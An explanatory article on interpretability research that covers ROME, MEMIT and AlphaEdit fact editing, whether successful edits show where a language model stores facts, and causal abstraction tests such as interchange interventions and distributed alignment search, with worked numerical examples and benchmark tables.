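Suppose a layer has two neurons and two outputs, and W is the identity matrix, so the layer returns every key unchanged. The layer has stored 100 keys, of which 99 are (0, 1) and one is (1, 0). C has 1 and 99 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The edit should make the key (1, 1) give (3, −1) instead of (1, 1).

The required change in the output, v\* − Wk\*, is (2, −2). C⁻¹k\* is (1, 1/99), and dividing it by k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* = 100/99 gives (0.99, 0.01). Multiplying the column (2, −2) by the row (0.99, 0.01) and adding the result to W gives a matrix with rows (2.98, 0.02) and (−1.98, 0.98).

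| Key | Copies stored | Output before | Output after ROME | Output if the update ignores C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | – | (1, 1) | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| (0, 1) | 99 | (0, 1) | (0.02, 0.98) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (2.98, −1.98) | (2, −1) |

ROME writes the new association exactly and barely changes the output for the common key, although that key overlaps with the edited one. An update that ignored C would also write the association, but it would greatly change the output for the common key. ROME changes the output for the rare key even more than that update would. The formula protects other facts only to the extent that their keys lie in directions the layer often uses.

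### How well ROME's edits worked

Meng and colleagues first tested single edits to GPT-2 XL on 10,000 questions from a dataset called zsRE. After the edit, the model gave the intended answer 99.8% of the time, up from 22.2%. Ordinary training on the new fact (fine-tuning) reached 99.6%, so this result is weak evidence about where the model stores facts. Two editing methods trained on zsRE did better than ROME on reworded questions.

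They therefore built a harder dataset, CounterFact, from 21,919 false statements, such as the claim that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. An edit must still work when the prompt is reworded, and it must not change the model's answers about similar subjects, such as the physicist Robert Millikan. The scores measure how often the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one for the edited subject, and how often it still gives the true answer the higher probability for similar subjects. A model with its knowledge scrambled would therefore score about 50% on every test.

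| Method | Edited statement | Other wordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| KE, a network trained to edit | 84.3% | 75.4% | 30.9% |
| MEND, a network trained to edit | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
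| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Every other method failed on at least one measure. Fine-tuning generalised well but changed the answers for most similar subjects. Limiting the weight changes reduced that side effect, but the edits then generalised poorly. The knowledge neuron method hardly changed the model's answers, though Dai and colleagues had developed it for filling in blanks with BERT, a different kind of model.

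The edits also affected longer text. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL completed "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie, who" with text crediting him with the first vaccine. Its text about Millikan still placed him in astronomy, as it had before the edit. Fifteen volunteers compared text from ROME with text from the limited form of fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to find ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent. The edits work in only one direction, so changing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change its output about Seattle's landmarks.

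Meng and colleagues also repeated the edits at different layers and tokens, which gave the result most directly relevant to location. The edits worked best at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers. Generalisation peaked at layer 18, close to where causal tracing had found the largest effect of the MLP layers, in a window centred on layer 17. They concluded that they had an understanding "not only of *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*".

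### From one fact to thousands

ROME handles one fact at a time, and repeated edits build up damage. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, found that it worked well for about 10 successive edits to GPT-J but was getting worse by 32. Their replacement, MEMIT, writes many facts together:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Δ is the change to W, K₁ holds the new keys, and R holds the differences between the desired outputs and the current ones. C₀ has the same role as C in ROME, but includes a factor that sets how much the old associations count. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out that both methods balance keeping old associations against adding new ones, but ROME requires an exact match for the new fact, while MEMIT only minimises the error. With C₀ = C in the two-by-two example, MEMIT would make about half of ROME's change and give (2,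 0) for the edited key instead of (3, −1).

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, causal tracing pointed to layers 3 to 8. MEMIT finds the state that the residual stream should have after layer 8, then has layer 3 supply a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest.

Even MEMIT does more damage when the edits arrive one after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that successive edits with either method increasingly affect other facts in the model. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent this by restricting where an edit can go. They collected the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀, and built a projection P that keeps only directions those keys do not use. Since PK₀ = 0,

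(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the edit has no effect on the outputs for those keys. If all 100 keys in the two-by-two example had been (0, 1), the first column of W would have been free. The rows (3, 0) and (−2, 1) would then give (3, −1) for the edited key and leave (0, 1) exactly as it was. Real layers have few completely unused directions, so AlphaEdit also counts those that the keys hardly use, which makes the protection approximate.

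The CounterFact scores for large numbers of edits are:

| Model and edits | Method | Edited statements | Other wordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 10,000 edits | None | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| | ROME, one at a time | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| | MEMIT, all together | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, 2,000 edits in batches of 100 | None | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| | MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
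| | AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

After 10,000 edits, ROME's scores are consistent with scrambled knowledge. AlphaEdit does far better than MEMIT on Llama 3, but its score for similar subjects still falls by more than 20 points, so its guarantee for the sampled keys does not extend to every related fact.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, closely matched these AlphaEdit scores but could not reproduce the published quality of the generated text. The text was often incoherent after editing, even when they replaced a faulty text-generation function, and they could not establish whether the edits or the remaining code caused this.

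AlphaEdit also worked on Qwen2.5-3B, where 99.8% of edits succeeded, but not on Gemma 2, where only 45% did. Gemma 2 rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which may invalidate the calculation of v\*. The method also appeared to fail on Phi-3, but this is weak evidence because that model had scored close to 50% before any edits.

After 5,000 edits, the success rate was 48–49% in all four models that Suresh and Hariharan tested at that scale. In GPT-J, it was back up to 97.8% after 10,000 edits. Further editing is unlikely to restore thousands of lost edits, so at least one of the GPT-J figures is suspect. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits.

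### From a working edit to a stored fact

The argument for storage in the middle MLP layers does not rest on the edits alone:

1. Causal tracing indicates that these layers matter for recall at the last token of the subject.
2. If they look up facts by subject, replacing the value for one subject should change that fact in every wording and leave other subjects alone.
3. ROME makes this replacement, and both things happen.
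4. The same edit works less well at other layers and tokens.
5. So the facts are stored in these layers, as associations between a subject and its properties.

This was a reasonable inference in 2022. Fine-tuning can easily make a model give a new answer, but it is hard to do this without either missing other wordings or changing answers about similar subjects. The storage hypothesis predicted where and how an edit could avoid both failures, and the prediction could easily have been wrong. ROME also uses as keys the activations that the name "Space Needle" already produces, so it doesn't have to teach the model to recognise the name. It would be surprising for an edit to carry over so well to new sentences if the edited layer had nothing to do with looking up facts about the subject.

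The value gives weaker support, because gradient descent optimizes it to produce the desired answer. Step 5 also depends on steps 3 and 4 having no other explanation, such as the edit overriding a fact stored elsewhere.

*Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (Gupta, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) extended the storage view from encyclopedic facts to common sense. The researchers had GPT-2 models judge whether statements such as "Soil absorbs oil" were plausible. Causal tracing found important layers at the subject, the verb and the object. A version of MEMIT adapted to use all three positions corrected mistakes better than further fine-tuning, by about 11 points on a standard accuracy measure (F1) in GPT-2 XL. However, tracing showed no clear pattern until the researchers had fine-tuned the models on the task, so the fine-tuning itself may have created the localised judgments.

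Theoretical work also favours ROME's picture over knowledge neurons. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that an MLP can be rewritten exactly as an associative memory of example inputs and outputs, under a mild condition on the examples. They also constructed MLPs that store facts using close to the fewest weights that information theory allows, and they say real language models are about as efficient. Models that give each fact its own neurons need more weights than this.

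The theorem applies to any MLP, whatever it has learned, so it does not show that the examples in a trained language model are facts. Garcia and colleagues also edited facts in small transformers by replacing the whole MLP with a new one. This was almost perfectly accurate even when they changed 10% of the facts, while the score of earlier editing methods fell as low as about 30%. In those transformers, though, the facts were in the MLP because the researchers had put them there.

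## Does a successful edit show where a fact is stored?

ROME changes a model's answer about the Space Needle by rewriting one matrix in one layer, and Meng and colleagues concluded that such layers store facts. That conclusion combines four claims, each of which calls for a different experiment:

| Claim about a layer | Most direct test |
|---|---|
| Information about the fact passes through it when the model answers | Patch or delete the layer's activations |
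| Its weights store the fact | Exchange weights between a model that has learned the fact and one that has not |
| Changing its weights can change the answer | Edit the layer |
| Changing its weights works better than changing another layer's | Make the same edit at every layer |

An edit can change a model's answer without changing the place where the fact is stored. Similarly, a telephone company can redirect calls to a new number without reprinting the directory, so a working redirect doesn't show where callers found the old number.

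### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing and editing only in averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared them fact by fact. If editing works by replacing a fact in the place identified by tracing, facts with stronger tracing effects at layer 6 should be easier to edit there.

They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. They then had ROME write in a false answer at layer 6, its default for this model, and separately at eight other layers between the first and the last (28). The score for each edit was:

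rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the new answer, so an edit that raises it from 0.20 to 0.92 scores 0.72/0.80 = 0.9.

At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse where the tracing effect was larger. At most layers the correlation was close to zero. Across all edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

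The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks, because most of the variance probably comes from the gap between layer 28, the last layer tested, and the rest. ROME averaged above 96% at every other layer. At layer 6 the average was 99%, which left little variation for tracing to predict. This ceiling is unlikely to fully explain why tracing predicted so little, because Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they scored edits on reworded prompts or similar subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL. Since edits worked at almost every layer tested, a successful edit also cannot show which layer stores the fact.

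Tracing and editing also set the model different tasks. Tracing starts with a noisy subject and looks for activations that bring back the true answer, while ROME starts with a clean subject and writes in a false one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing tasks:

- Tracing Reversal makes the model give the answer it gave when the subject was noisy.
- Fact Erasure lowers the probability of the true answer.
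- Fact Amplification raises it.
- Fact Forcing keeps the subject noisy and changes the weights until the model gives the true answer anyway.

Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the explained variance in edit success across all tasks and editing methods, even for erasing a fact, where one would expect the location to matter. The link was clearest in Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3 points. Hase and colleagues attribute this to the noisy input, which only this task shares with tracing. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

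In their view, tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact, while editing shows where a change can override it. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit to one layer may outweigh the contributions of five or ten others. They summarise the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They still credit tracing with revealing the role of the MLP layers at the last subject token, where ROME works best on average.

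Hase and colleagues often describe the tracing peak as where a fact is stored, but tracing copies activations and does not change the weights. Their results are strong evidence that the layers a fact passes through are a poor guide to the best layer to edit, but they provide much less evidence about which weights store the fact.

A few examples from later work also make it hard to treat the tracing peak as the place where a fact is stored. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites a follow-up that confirmed the weak link in more models, and uses gradients instead of tracing to choose a layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that the tracing peak for the Eiffel Tower's location was at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. Rewording a prompt does not change the model's weights, so at least some of these peaks reflect how the model processes the sentence.

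### Grammar neurons and one-way facts

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the same methods to grammar. They used Dai and colleagues' procedure to look for the BERT neurons that matter most when the model chooses between singular "this" or "that" and plural "these" or "those". The procedure identified just two neurons, one for singular and one for plural. It found the plural neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and the singular neuron for 93% of the nouns paired with "this" and 75% of those paired with "that".

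Setting the plural neuron to zero also made "two", "both" and "several" less likely, although the search had not included them. But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", a word that often appears with plural nouns but does not require them. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neurons reflect which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Zeroing the neurons also had a limited effect, reversing at most 5.2% of BERT's choices.

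ROME's edits were far more reliable, but in two tests they did not carry over to a reversed or reworded version of the edited fact. After an edit changed the capital of Canada to Rome, GPT-2 XL still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for "my toothache" but still a dentist for "my tooth pain". Niu and colleagues argue that MLP layers hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

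Those who believe that MLP layers store facts have a good answer to part of this. A model must also store its grammar somewhere in its weights, so grammatical neurons are not evidence against storage. They show only that the method also works on things other than facts. A store also doesn't have to work in both directions. An English–French dictionary stores translations even though it is little help to someone looking up a French word. Similarly, ROME's keys come from the subject alone.

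An experiment by Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), reported in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, supports this answer. They worked with masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden words in any order and can use the text on both sides. From a single statement, they wrote one association from subject to object and another from object to subject into the same early MLP layers. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA-8B and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream-7B. Adding the association from object to subject can therefore correct much of a one-way edit's failure on reversed questions, at least in this kind of model.

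The toothache example is harder to answer. A defender can say that "toothache" and "tooth pain" produce different keys, but this concedes that an entry may belong to a phrase rather than to the thing the phrase names. That is close to what Niu and colleagues mean by a pattern of tokens. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as knowledge, but their examples show that ROME can change something narrower than a fact.

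### Testing what follows from an edit

If a model used a single record of a fact, changing that record should also change what the model infers from it. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) calls this portability. For example, after an edit that changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should say that he studied in Boston, not Dublin. Niu and colleagues summarise the results as about 50% success on such questions, compared with 90% on simple rewordings of the edited fact.

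In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a set of 5,000 edits with tests of their consequences. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the edited model should also identify Prince as the brother's sibling, and the brother as a sibling of "the founder of Paisley Park Records". Its answers about who Prince's existing sister and mother are should stay the same. Three popular editing methods often failed these tests in five models.

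Stating the new fact in the prompt gave the best scores. The same models could therefore draw more of the fact's consequences when the prompt contained it, so their reasoning ability was not the only problem. Editing the weights did not make the fact available in the same way as stating it in the prompt.

This is evidence against a single record that the model uses for every purpose, but the MLP layers could still store facts. A model may have learned separately that Messi plays in Miami and that he lives there, in which case changing one association would not change the other. Questions that need two steps are a better test, because the model has to combine the edited fact with another. *MQuAKE* (2023) tested edited versions of GPT-J on questions of two to four steps, and accuracy was much lower with three or four steps than with two.

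He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, found that the depth of an edit matters here. A typical question asks which country the world's tallest building is in. An edit can change the first step (which building is the tallest) or the second (where that building is). Accuracy after ROME edits to GPT-J was as follows:

| Layer edited | First step, asked directly | Two-step question | Second step, asked directly | Two-step question |
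|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |

When the edited fact is needed for the first step of a two-step question, early edits work better on both direct and two-step questions. When it is needed for the second step, moving the edit later makes the direct answer worse but the two-step answer better. According to He and colleagues, this is because the model has to identify the building before it can look up the country, so a fact about the building edited into layer 5 comes too early to help. The best layer therefore depends on how the model will need the fact, even though Hase and colleagues had found little difference between layers on direct questions.

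Writing the same fact into six layers raised average two-step accuracy from 16.1% to 31.6%, but the share of similar subjects for which the model still preferred the true answer fell from 76.3% to 17.0%. The extra copies made the new fact easier to retrieve, but they also led the model to apply it more often to subjects the edit should not have affected.

### Damage, and what counts as success

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, investigated why edits harm unrelated knowledge. They trained a small transformer on 2,048 invented entities arranged in rings, where each entity had neighbours one to four places away in either direction. The model's activations came to reflect the rings. Using ROME to change one entity's neighbour also distorted the activations for other entities, more so when the new neighbour was further from the old one. Nishi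 and colleagues saw similar effects in Llama and Mamba models when they edited facts about the days of the week. If many facts depend on a shared arrangement of activations, an edit to one fact can succeed even though no part of the edited layer stores only that fact.

The measured success of edits also depends on the test. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called QAEdit from 19,249 questions in ordinary question-answering datasets, and edited models to correct their wrong answers. Six editing methods averaged 38.5% success on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with about 96% under the usual tests.

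Those tests feed the model the correct answer's earlier tokens while it predicts the later ones, and they cut off the output at the correct answer's length. This hides many errors. When a ROME-edited Llama 3 8B generated every token itself, it was right 95.4% of the time if the testers cut off the output at the correct length, but only 47.8% if they let it run until it stopped on its own. One edited model gave the correct answer "April 1st" and then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits in succession, after which none of the three models got more than 0.2% of answers right when edited with ROME or MEMIT, compared with between 23% and 53% when edited with a form of fine-tuning.

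These failures matter more for using editing in practice than for the dispute about storage, since an edit in exactly the right place could still make a model produce incoherent text. But one comparison weakens the original argument, which relied on ROME generalising without side effects where fine-tuning could not. In Llama-2-7b-chat, fine-tuning beat ROME on the edited questions (61.1% to 58.5%) and on rewordings of them (56.0% to 41.1%), and single edits by any method did little harm to unrelated answers. However, the unrelated questions were an easier test than CounterFact's prompts about similar subjects, so ROME may still be more precise.

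### The best possible edit in a random place

Hase and colleagues had compared editing with tracing. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked whether a successful edit is evidence about location at all. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, using questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

They first repeated an earlier method that uses probes to choose the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, that best separate true answers from false ones. Adding a "truthful" direction to the outputs of those heads made the model more truthful. Editing 16 randomly chosen heads in the same way was much less effective, and the difference was far too large to be chance. This looks like good evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

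However, the directions came from the same activations as the probes, so a head with a poor probe would also tend to get a poor direction. To separate the quality of the place from the quality of the edit, Wang and Veitch used training to search for the best edit at each set of heads:

change to the residual stream = (a · o) × (W₁b₁ + W₂b₂ + … )

Here o is the combined output of all the heads in a layer, a determines how strongly the edit applies, and each Wb is what the edit writes through one head. Wang and Veitch allowed b to differ from zero only for the chosen heads. The best edit at the 16 heads chosen by the probes worked about as well as training all the heads, but in many cases the best edit at 16 random heads did too. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that each worked as well alone, none of which had high probe accuracy.

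The single-head edits are less local than they sound. They write through one head, but they can use information from all 32 heads in the layer because a · o depends on all of them. This makes the result less surprising, but the result still shows that an edit can change a behaviour by writing to a place with no special connection to it.

The experiment concerned truthfulness, and ROME has less freedom in what it changes. But ROME's search for a new value may also find pathways that the model does not normally use. Researchers who want to use an edit as evidence of location should therefore optimise the same edit at other locations in the model. Hase and colleagues came close to doing this for facts, and ROME's success at nearly every layer suggests that being able to overwrite a fact is very weak evidence of where it was stored.

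### Evidence that does not depend on editing

Other evidence supports the case for the early-to-middle MLP layers. Guo and colleagues cite a 2023 study of recall by Geva and colleagues for a sequence much like the one Meng and colleagues proposed. In models that process text from left to right, attributes of the subject accumulate at the subject's position before the model processes the words that specify which attribute to recall. The model later selects the relevant attribute at the last position.

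Diffusion language models provide a further check because they do not learn by predicting the next word. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared two of them with two left-to-right models of similar size. In all four, causal tracing peaked in the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token, though the peaks were weaker and broader in the diffusion models. Deleting MLP outputs gave the same location, so the result does not depend only on adding noise and restoring activations. Edits also worked best in the early-to-middle layers, but the best range did not exactly match the tracing peak. Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying them.

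Guo and colleagues hid the subject instead of adding noise and found that the early layers of LLaDA-8B work as a group. Restoring any one MLP layer recovered no more than about 3% of the lost probability. Restoring MLP layers 1 to 8 together recovered 78%, and adding the attention from layer 0 raised this to 94%. That attention carries the wording of the question to the subject's position, where the MLP layers can use it. These results make it very likely that recall passes through the early MLP layers at the subject, but they don't show what the different weights contribute.

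Garcia and colleagues showed that MLPs can store facts by building ones that do, but storing a fact correctly was not enough for a small transformer to answer correctly. By their definition, an MLP stores a fact if its output matches the right answer better than any other. But attention passes the MLP a slightly inaccurate version of the key, so the transformer retrieves the fact reliably only if the right answer matches better by a large enough margin. A model can therefore fail to state a fact that one of its layers stores, and its behaviour alone would not reveal that the fact is stored.

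To find which weights hold an ability in a trained model, researchers can transplant the weights themselves. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, did this with pairs of models that share an architecture, one of them a base model and the other trained further to follow instructions. They gave both models the same input, copied the weights of one head or neuron from the trained model into the base model, and measured how far this moved an internal state towards the trained model's:

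effect of component c = (F_patched − F_base) / (F_trained − F_base)

F measures how closely the state matches a direction that makes the base model follow the instruction. The researchers also copied activations between the two models for comparison.

With the instruction to answer in capital letters, copying activations mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights mostly picked out neurons in early layers. Deleting a few of the heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads mainly collect and pass on a signal that the neurons help to create. Someone who used only activation patching could have wrongly concluded that training had stored the ability in the heads.

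Transplanting weights comes closer to testing storage than ROME does, because the weights come from training rather than from a search for whatever produces the right output. But it locates only the difference between two models, and Sun and colleagues tested instructions, not facts. An equivalent test for the Space Needle would be to train one copy of a model on text that gives the landmark's location and another on the same text with the location removed, then transplant the weights one layer at a time.

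## Causal abstraction: testing whether a network implements an algorithm

Transplanting activations or weights can show which parts of a network an answer depends on, but not what calculation those parts perform. A network that adds three numbers correctly might add the first two and then the third, or the last two and then the first. A patching experiment could find an important unit in either case.

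Researchers use causal abstraction to test claims about the calculation itself. They write down an algorithm that a person can follow, propose which part of the network holds each intermediate result, and check whether changing those parts has the effects the algorithm predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", because researchers specify the algorithm before they look for it in the network. Wang and colleagues used the opposite order on the indirect object circuit, finding important heads first and then interpreting them.

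### Two descriptions that have to agree

The theory treats the network and the algorithm as causal models, each with a set of variables and a rule for computing every variable from others. The network is the low-level model and may have millions of variables, while the algorithm is the high-level model and may have only five or six. An alignment assigns each high-level variable a group of units and a function τ that maps the units' values to the variable's value. For example, τ might map any activation above zero to "true".

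There are then two ways to work out what an intervention does in high-level terms. One is to intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result. The other is to translate the intervention first and carry it out in the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if both ways always give the same result:

τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

Here ω(i) is the high-level translation of the intervention i. Many values that experimenters could force on a unit have no translation, so they use values the network produces on other inputs. In an interchange intervention, they patch an activation from the run on a source input into the run on a base input, then compare the network's output with the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap.

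### Adding three numbers

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues explained the test with a network that adds x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = x + y, holds S at some location L, and then computes S + z. Testing this on one pair of inputs takes four steps:

1. Run the algorithm on the base input (1, 2, 3). S is 3 and the output is 6.
2. Run it on the source input (4, 5, 6). S is 9 and the output is 15.
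3. Run it on the base input again with S set to 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Make the same swap in the network by copying the activation at L from the source run into the base run. The hypothesis predicts an output of 12.

Since 12 is the right answer to neither input, a network that gives it is probably not just repeating one of its two original answers. One success is still weak evidence, so experimenters repeat the test on many pairs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

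IIA = swaps where the network's output matches the algorithm's / all swaps

Two hypothetical networks, A and B, both add x, y and z perfectly. In A, location L holds x + y, while in B, L holds only x and another location holds y + z.

| Base | Source | Algorithm's prediction | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| (4, 5, 6) | (1, 2, 3) | 9 | 9 | 12 |
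| (1, 2, 3) | (7, 2, 0) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (2, 0, 5) | (3, 3, 1) | 11 | 11 | 8 |

Network A has an IIA of 100% and network B has an IIA of 25%, although they would have the same ordinary accuracy on any test set. Network B matches the prediction only when the base and source inputs have the same second number, so testing too many such pairs would inflate its IIA. Network B would have an IIA of 100% if it were tested against the algorithm it follows, x + (y + z).

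A location that the network ignores can also pass some tests, because the algorithm sometimes predicts no change. Geiger and colleagues therefore required their results to include swaps that should change the output.

### Early tests on language

Geiger had first used interchange interventions a year earlier, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. For *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020), Geiger, Richardson and Potts built 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in one word. "The children are holding flowers" entails "The children are holding plants", and putting "not" in both sentences reverses the direction. A short algorithm solves every example by finding the relation between the two words and reversing it if "not" is present.

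A fine-tuned version of BERT got 90% of the negated examples right, including examples with words it had never seen negated in training. To find out whether it followed the algorithm, the researchers tried swaps at 36 locations and picked the most promising one, at layer 3 above the changed word in the second sentence. There they made about 7 million swaps, one for every pair of examples. The swaps did not always have the result the algorithm predicted, but the researchers found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples in which every swap did. If the swaps had random effects, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would be below 10⁻⁸.

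Ruling out random effects is a weak test, and the largest group contains less than 4% of the examples. This evidence supports little more than the conclusion that BERT "partially" embeds the algorithm. BERT could embed it to a greater extent than the results show, since the researchers ran the full experiment at only one location and did not search exhaustively for groups.

The 2021 study used harder sentences with words such as "every", "some" and "no", on which BERT scored 88.5% and an LSTM 46.3%. For nearly every intermediate step of the algorithm, the results of the swaps matched the algorithm on a much larger set of examples in BERT than in the LSTM. But Geiger and colleagues tested each step separately, so they did not show that BERT carries out the whole algorithm at once.

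Researchers can also train a network to follow an algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) proposed this to make BERT fully represent what it had represented only in part. During training, the network must give the right answer to each ordinary input and, after a swap, the output that the algorithm predicts. According to an introduction from the Stanford AI Lab, ordinary training does not guarantee that a network follows the algorithm, since a network can have perfect accuracy on a task and imperfect IIA.

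### Why single neurons were not enough

These early tests gave each variable its own set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, showed how this can fail with a network of two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The inputs are 0 or 1, and the network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The obvious algorithm stores each input in its own variable and checks that both are 1. If the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1), replacing the first variable's base value with its source value should change the output to "true".

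| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |
| Base with h₁ from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | false |
| Base with the rotated coordinate y₁ from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |

Swapping h₁ fails because each unit mixes both inputs. The weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so rotating the activations back gives coordinates y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂. Swapping y₁ and then reapplying the rotation gives the predicted answer.

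In general, a swap of this kind replaces the base activation with

h_new = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_base + P₁Rh_source)

R is the rotation. P₁ keeps the rotated coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the rest to zero, and P₀ does the opposite. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds R by gradient descent. It makes swaps, compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's predictions, and adjusts R to reduce the difference. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

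Geiger and colleagues tried this on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. The answer is "true" for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) but "false" for (A, B, C, C). They hypothesized that the network checks each pair for equality and then compares the results. DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 100%, while a search over groups of neurons reached at most 60%. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to learn the rotation. DAS never got above 55% for the hypothesis that the network stores the first object's identity, so it could not make every hypothesis fit.

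DAS also reached an IIA of 100% on BERT with the sentences about plants and flowers, using one variable for negation and another for the relation between the two words. A second search within the directions for the relation split them into one part for each word, with an IIA of 97–98%. BERT apparently stored the two words separately in these directions. Swapping both words also swaps their relation, so even a perfect IIA can leave it unclear what a variable represents. The same check failed on the equality network (51%), which suggests that this network does represent equality.

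### Price ranges in Alpaca

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Each prompt gave a price range, such as $1.30 to $8.55, and an amount, such as $3.50. Alpaca had to answer "yes" only if the amount was in the range, and it was right 85% of the time. The paper's version of the search, Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. When the search succeeded, each variable needed 5–10% of the activation's dimensions.

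They tested four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly:

| Intermediate variables | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint of the range | 70% | about 60% |
| The range as a single item | 72% | about 60% |

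The results clearly favour the two algorithms that compare the amount with the limits. The first is the second with one variable left out, so the two are compatible. An IIA can exceed the model's accuracy of 85% because a swap sometimes corrects an error. Alpaca seems to make the comparisons by about layer 10, shortly after reading the amount, and later copy the results to the end of the prompt.

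The rotation also worked under new conditions. One learned on the range $5.49–$8.49 had an IIA of 95% on $2.51–$5.51. IIA was 83% when the prompt began with irrelevant text, and also when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". These results matter because critics worry that a search this flexible, with 16.8 million adjustable numbers in R, may create the structure it reports. In an untrained model of the same design, the search reached an IIA of 69%, close to the score for always giving the most common answer, but IIA fell to 0% in the tests of new conditions.

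The low scores are weaker evidence than the high ones because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, Alpaca could represent a midpoint in a nonlinear way that no rotation would isolate.

### How Llama counts months

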